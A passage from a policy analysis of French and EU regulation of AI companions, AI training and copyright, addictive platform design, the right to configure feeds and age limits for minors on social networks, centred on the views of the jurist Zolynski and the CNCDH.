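Article 50 doesn't help him, since he already has the information it guarantees. The article also requires companies and other organisations to tell people when they use emotion recognition on them. But the Act limits that term to systems that use biometric data, such as a face or a voice, so the requirement doesn't cover a companion that infers his mood from the words he types.

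Article 5 is more promising. The messages might count as manipulative, and his age might make him vulnerable under the Act. A regulator would still have to show that the messages distort his decisions and are likely to harm him significantly. A lost hour and a subscription fee are probably not enough, though cutting himself off from his family for months might be. The CNPEN also pointed to older French law, including the ban on deceptive commercial practices and the crime of abusing a person's weakness.

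### Is disclosure enough?

There is a reasonable case for requiring only disclosure. The widower is an adult, he enjoys the conversations, and he may have few others. People also ask chatbots questions about sex or mental health that they would not ask a doctor. A legal limit on warmth would be hard to write, because "I'm glad you're back" is harmless in a language course and more troubling in a product sold to lonely people. Developers who feared fines might make every assistant colder, the kind of excess Opinion 7 warned against.

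However, users can become attached to a chatbot without holding any false belief that disclosure would correct. The Canadian who used a chatbot to imitate his girlfriend had no such belief. Disclosure also leaves users to resist a system that its maker may have trained to prolong conversations, and young children or people with dementia may not understand the notice. Opinion 3 recommended asking for consent, but this is only a partial answer because in practice the request could become another screen that users click through.

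The CNPEN had already proposed firmer design limits for chatbots that imitate the dead. It wanted rules on how long they operate, what vocabulary they use and what they are called, and on the consent of the person imitated. A Japanese company had built such a robot to run for only 49 days, the traditional period of mourning.

The argument for limits on design seems stronger for companions, but little evidence supports it. The CNPEN relied mainly on examples, acknowledged in 2021 that scientific studies were scarce, and left long-term effects as a question for research. This lack of evidence favours narrow rules. A ban on training companions to maximise time spent, or on simulated distress when a user wants to leave, would restrict a commercial choice but preserve most of a companion's warmth. It would also be easier to enforce than a general duty not to seem too human.

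### Copyright

Copyright is closer to Zolynski's speciality, and she sits on the CSPLA, the culture minister's copyright council. But other people signed the reports that have shaped the recent French debate on AI training. The CSPLA's president, Jean-Philippe Mochon, and the law professor Alexandra Bensamoun represented the council at a National Assembly inquiry hearing in February 2026. Their positions and the copyright passages of Opinion 7 are not evidence of Zolynski's views.

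In those passages, the CNPEN mostly raised questions. A 2019 EU directive allows companies to copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access and the rightsholder has not opted out. The CNPEN asked how and when rightsholders can opt out in practice, and whether an opt-out is sufficient, given that legislators had not imagined systems that generate new texts from existing ones. It observed that an AI system cannot be an author because it has no legal personality, and suggested treating works made with AI's help differently from works generated entirely by AI. It recommended only more research and talks between states.

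The AI Act has since required providers of general-purpose models to respect opt-outs and publish a summary of their training content. In *Création, diffusion et acquisition des connaissances*, the report of the National Assembly inquiry, Chudeau and Calvez (2026) accept that this seems to confirm that the exception covers AI training, but they find the result unsatisfactory. Some companies trained on pirated libraries, to which they had no lawful access. International copyright law also limits exceptions to special cases that do not interfere with the normal sale of a work, and Bensamoun doubts that copying on this scale qualifies. The French company Mistral AI told the inquiry that the exception is what allows it to train, and that its American and Chinese competitors face much looser rules.

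The practical obstacle for rights holders is proving that their works were used. French news publishers needed more than eighteen months to show that Common Crawl, a database widely used for AI training, contained their articles. Scam, a French authors' society, wrote to 177 AI providers and obtained three meetings. Government-sponsored talks between rights holders and AI providers ended in late 2025 without a published report. Publishers and authors have also sued Meta in Paris over its alleged use of a collection of more than 200,000 books.

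By July 2026 the Senate had passed a bill under which courts would presume that an AI provider had used a work unless the provider proved otherwise. Chudeau and Calvez urged the National Assembly to take it up. They also recommended a compulsory European register of opt-outs and a law denying copyright to works generated entirely by AI. The presumption would help authors who cannot inspect a training set, but it would not settle whether the use was lawful. A provider that admitted copying a book could still rely on the 2019 exception if it had lawful access and the author had not opted out.

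## Platform design, user choice and the protection of minors

Zolynski's own views on design are much easier to find for social networks than for AI companions. She mainly argues that the law should govern how a service is designed as well as the content it carries. She explained this under oath on 26 May 2025 to a National Assembly inquiry into TikTok's effects on minors, placing responsibility on companies that make money from engagement and whose design choices harm the young (transcript in Assemblée nationale, *Commission d’enquête sur les effets psychologiques de TikTok sur les mineurs*, 2025).

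Platforms have to remove illegal posts they know about, but much of what harms teenagers is legal. One video about extreme dieting may do little damage, but a recommendation system can serve an evening of them, which can do a great deal. Zolynski wanted the law to target this "spiral" effect and called for a ban on designs that produce it. She was more cautious about banning the posts themselves, because a broad ban could silence people who want to describe what they are going through.

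She was also doubtful about classing platforms as publishers, which would make it much easier to hold them liable for users' posts. Guilhem Julia, a private-law lecturer at Sorbonne Paris Nord University who testified beside her, thought TikTok's active role in promoting some posts could justify this. Zolynski pointed out that the EU's Court of Justice had not accepted that YouTube's recommendations made it a publisher. She preferred to make platforms separately responsible for their design, which would avoid the old distinction between hosts and publishers.

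### The right to configure

Zolynski's main remedy is the right to configure (*droit au paramétrage*), which would let users decide what they receive on a platform and whom they reach. It followed a broader "right to the protection of attention", which Zolynski, Le Roy and Levin proposed in a 2019 article. According to the summary in *Votre attention, s'il vous plaît !* (2022), platforms would have to tell users how and why they capture attention, and capture no more of it than the service needs. Alombert and Kokshagina led that report for the CNNum, which Zolynski had left in 2017. They presented the right to configure as an option for debate, and took their description of it from a 2021 CNCDH opinion on online hate.

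If a fourteen-year-old girl watched a few videos about dieting and then got little else, a right to configure would let her refuse that subject, favour others and change how the platform presents the rest. She could also limit her feed to friends and accounts she follows, or switch to one that no algorithm has personalised. The CNCDH wanted a quick version of these settings for most people and a detailed one for those who want to adjust more. At the inquiry, Zolynski also called for a way to reset a feed that has filled with harmful posts. She wanted settings to take effect quickly, and argued that a "not interested" button that changes nothing is deceptive.

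Zolynski also wanted platforms to adopt protective defaults, because a fourteen-year-old may never open the settings menu. She welcomed the European Commission's draft guidelines on Article 28 of the DSA, which covers minors, because they took up many proposals she had supported. According to the CNCDH, the final guidelines of July 2025 recommend that minors' accounts be private by default and that nobody be able to add minors to a group without their explicit consent. They also recommend that autoplay, push notifications and read receipts be off by default, and that platforms adjust their recommendation systems so that children do not get stuck in "rabbit holes" of similar content.

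The DSA already gives users a more limited choice, since Article 38 requires the largest platforms to offer a non-profiled feed. The company decides what that feed contains and can keep the personalised one as the default. The CNCDH found that these alternatives were often hard to reach and sometimes did not last. In October 2025, in a case brought by the digital rights group Bits of Freedom, an Amsterdam court ruled against Meta because Facebook and Instagram had hidden the non-profiled feed behind a logo and kept returning users to the personalised one. Existing law may therefore already require platforms to preserve users' choices. A right to configure would add control over subjects and senders, and the defaults Zolynski proposes would protect people who choose nothing.

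However, a setting is useful only if the alternative it offers is good. The CNCDH cites research showing that chronological feeds, the usual "neutral" option, can expose users to more abusive and unreliable content and reward accounts that post constantly. Users may also return to the personalised feed because they find the chronological one dull. For the girl in the example, a chronological feed would help only if the accounts she follows do not post about dieting.

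Jean Cattan, then secretary general of the CNNum, said in an interview with Florian Forestier that Zolynski's work had brought the right to configure into the council's work and into public debate. Forestier had himself worked on the idea with her. In a 2021 white paper, the two had made fifteen proposals on attention with Stefana Broadbent and Mehdi Khamassi. The same four wrote the 2024 book *Pour une nouvelle culture de l'attention*, which the CNCDH later cited among works that shift the focus from content to design.

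The proposal also appears in *Enfants et écrans. À la recherche du temps perdu*, a report on children and screens that a commission including Zolynski gave President Emmanuel Macron in April 2024. She told the inquiry under oath that the report's 29 recommendations should work as a system. She also defended its calls for a firmer stance on addictive interfaces, the right to configure, protective defaults and support for services that do not depend on capturing users' attention.

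### The disagreements at the TikTok inquiry

Laure Miller, the inquiry's rapporteur, asked whether France could use its public-health powers to act alone while the EU moved slowly. According to the Assemblée nationale transcript, Zolynski answered that the most could be gained at EU level, where negotiators can put more pressure on platforms. She advised helping to enforce the DSA rather than starting a new debate, and warned against forceful political action that everyone knows to be futile. France had already acted alone in 2023 with a law requiring parental consent before under-15s could join a social network, but it never took effect because it encroached on EU powers. Zolynski did see a use for French initiatives coordinated with the Commission, such as the 2023 law on influencers.

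Julia also wanted a common European position, but he saw more room for national law. The DSA requires platforms to act on illegal content but does not define it precisely, so he suggested that France could use public-health grounds to ban posts that glorify dangerous behaviour. Zolynski agreed that France can decide what is illegal, as it had done with sexual deepfakes, but she worried about how broad such a ban might be.

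Joëlle Toledano, an emeritus economics professor and member of the CNNum, had less faith in the EU. She said that the DSA and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant platforms, had produced only "conformité molle", or soft compliance. In her view, a French measure of doubtful legality could still succeed if three or four other countries came to support it.

Events since then support Zolynski on the DSA's reach and Toledano on its speed. In February 2026, after a two-year investigation, the Commission reached a preliminary finding that TikTok's addictive design breached the DSA. It asked TikTok to change the service's basic design, for example by turning off infinite scroll or adding effective screen-time breaks. At a round table that March, the MEP Stéphanie Yon-Courtin criticised the delay and blamed it partly on a lack of political will (recorded in e-Enfance's *Les droits des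 mineurs dans l’environnement numérique*, 2026).

The witnesses also disagreed about algorithmic pluralism, which would open platforms so that users could choose recommendation systems made by third parties. Zolynski supported it, and had already recommended it during a national consultation on the news media. Cattan told Forestier that platforms could be required to provide a technical connection through which outside applications could add settings and functions. If a company built an extension to protect minors and the platform rejected it, citing security flaws, a regulator would settle the dispute. Arcep, the telecoms regulator, does this for network operators in under four months.

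Toledano liked the idea but doubted that it would work while the advertising model stayed in place. She asked who would pay for the alternative algorithms. She thought some charities might offer one, but that private companies would try to capture as much attention as TikTok does, leaving users with a copy of it. By her figures, TikTok earned $39 billion in 2024, three quarters of it from advertising. She wanted policy to address that income directly, and mentioned proposals to ban targeted advertising or tax it at up to 50%. She also favoured making companies, and even the people who build their algorithms, liable.

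Toledano's objection seems right about commercial suppliers. A charity or public broadcaster could run a feed with other aims, but someone would have to fund it, and Zolynski asked for public support without saying where the money would come from. The CNCDH has since proposed a levy on platforms in proportion to their monthly users, but the money would go to regulators, health care, research and civil society groups.

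Julia raised a different doubt, calling it completely illusory to expect changes in the design of the algorithms, which copyright and trade secrecy protect. Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to inspect the code, but it is a weaker reason to think that a regulator cannot demand a result, such as an end to long runs of videos about self-harm. Later in the same hearing, Julia proposed keeping harmful posts out of TikTok's "For You" feed, which would require that kind of change.

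### The CNCDH's two lists

Zolynski returned to the subject in November 2025 with a legal study for Anses, the French health and safety agency, *Étude des dispositifs légaux relatifs à l'usage des réseaux sociaux par les mineurs*. It covers the existing law on minors' use of social networks, the issues at stake and the changes under way. She directed the study, so it is better evidence of her views than a committee opinion. The CNCDH quotes its observation that many reports now attribute possible harm to choices by providers whose business depends on users' attention.

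The CNCDH based a detailed scheme on that diagnosis in its unanimous opinion of 25 June 2026, which covers users of every age. It proposed two lists, following a model in EU consumer law. A blacklist would ban certain practices in all circumstances, including infinite scroll, autoplay, fake notifications and suggestions based on inferences that users cannot check or contest. A grey list would cover practices presumed harmful unless the company proves otherwise, such as loot boxes, game-like features and emotional appeals to stay. The drafting is untidy, since the blacklist includes rewards for logging in on consecutive days while the grey list includes "streaks", which are much the same thing.

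The CNCDH also recommended a right not to be disturbed, an idea it took from a 2023 European Parliament resolution. Users could switch off every function designed to attract their attention, and would see a warning if they turned one on. Other recommendations include the right to configure, a duty to offer algorithmic pluralism and a ban on chatbots designed to flatter their users.

Zolynski was probably closely involved, but the evidence is circumstantial and her exact role is not established. Neither the opening pages nor the annexes name a rapporteur. The CNCDH thanks students on the master's degree she runs for organising and transcribing the hearings, and a Paris 1 doctoral student for helping to prepare the opinion. Four of the people it heard, Cattan, Grinbaum, Sylvain and Villata, also spoke at the conference on AI companions that she opened. Some of the less common recommendations,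 including a committee of young users and a rapid warning system for new trends, match her testimony from the year before.

#### How the scheme would treat infinite scroll

Infinite scroll keeps loading posts so that the user never reaches the bottom of the page. The DSA does not ban the feature by name. If a sixteen-year-old scrolls until two every morning and becomes depressed, and the family sues under ordinary French liability law, it has to prove that the design caused the depression. The CNCDH recognises that this is difficult.

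Under the CNCDH's scheme, the company could not offer infinite scroll to anyone and would have to build in a stopping point, such as a button that loads the next page. If it kept the feature, it would be automatically liable to those harmed. For a practice on the grey list, the family would first present some evidence of harm. The company would then have to show that its design respected users' autonomy and did not exploit their weaknesses. The CNCDH borrowed this division of the burden of proof from discrimination law, in which a job applicant only has to present facts that suggest discrimination.

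The opinion is unclear on the hardest point, which is who must prove that the banned practice caused the damage. In its reasoning, the CNCDH refers to damage resulting from the practice, which seems to leave the family to prove the cause. Its recommendation makes the company liable as soon as a victim alleges damage. The wording in the reasoning would not help the family much, while the recommendation could make a company pay for a depression that began with a death in the family. A better rule would presume that the practice caused the harm and let the company show otherwise.

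The evidence of harm is also weaker than an absolute ban implies. Antonin Atger, a doctoral researcher in social psychology, told the Assemblée nationale inquiry that studies link heavy TikTok use with anxiety and depression but do not show which causes which. Anxious people may use it more. The CNCDH cites a simulation that attributes 600,000 additional cases of depression in France to excessive use of social networks, but a simulation has to assume that such use causes depression. Infinite scroll also appears in search results and photo albums, where it is probably harmless. It would fit better on the grey list, at least for adults.

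### Age limits and pending laws

The French parliament has focused on age limits. A bill that grew out of the TikTok inquiry would bar under-15s from social networks that endanger them. Both chambers passed versions of it in early 2026, but a joint committee had yet to meet when the CNCDH adopted its opinion in late June.

The case for a ban is that children are using these services now, while design rules take years. At the round table recorded by e-Enfance, a member of Algos Victima, a group of families taking legal action against TikTok, compared social networks to a sea full of sharks. The speaker said that a parent who knows about the sharks does not ask whether the child wants to swim, and that lawmakers seemed to be trying to educate the sharks. Yon-Courtin wanted a common European rule, because platforms benefit when countries choose different ages. In November 2025 the European Parliament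 had adopted a report she had worked on, which called for a minimum age of 13 and parental permission between 13 and 16.

Arthur Delaporte, the member of parliament who chaired the TikTok inquiry, accepted that a minimum age could give parents a useful reference point, but doubted it would solve much. He described a girl who discovered social networks at fifteen and a half, became severely depressed within six months and killed herself. A ban for under-15s would not have protected her. He also argued that younger teenagers need somewhere to find information and express themselves, and that many would get around a ban. Many had already tried to do so in Australia, which had introduced an age limit three months earlier. A Commission official at the e-Enfance event, however, thought it was too early to judge the Australian results.

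Zolynski took no position on an age ban itself at the inquiry. When she warned about futile action, she was answering a question about the 2023 law and referring to France's powers. The children and screens report, which she co-signed, advised keeping children off social networks until 15 and then allowing only "ethical" ones, so she seems to accept an age threshold at least as guidance. In June 2026 the CNCDH neither endorsed nor rejected a ban, but insisted that the debate should not distract from design. The two measures are compatible. An age limit would not have helped the girl Delaporte described, and a design law cannot yet protect twelve-year-olds because it is still under discussion.

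Since her warning, the Commission's July 2025 guidelines have made clear, according to Delaporte, that member states may set a minimum age, but France still cannot tell platforms how to check it. Enforcement is therefore now the weaker part of a national ban. On 16 June 2026, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a related case, C-188/24, in which Czech pornography companies had challenged French age-check rules. The case raised the question of how far a country can impose such rules on services based elsewhere in the EU. The under-15 bill raises the same question, since most large social networks have their European base in Ireland. The CNCDH cites the judgment only in a footnote, to support treating platforms as designers of digital environments.

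The guidelines are not binding. The CNCDH wants to extend them to adults and make them the basis of a general duty of fair design. It also hopes to strengthen the Digital Fairness Act, a planned EU consumer law on manipulative and addictive design. The Commission was still preparing the act in June 2026, and the CNCDH considered the plans too narrow. It wanted the law to cover social networks and chatbots as well as online marketplaces. The two lists would fit well in the act, because EU consumer law already has a blacklist of unfair commercial practices.
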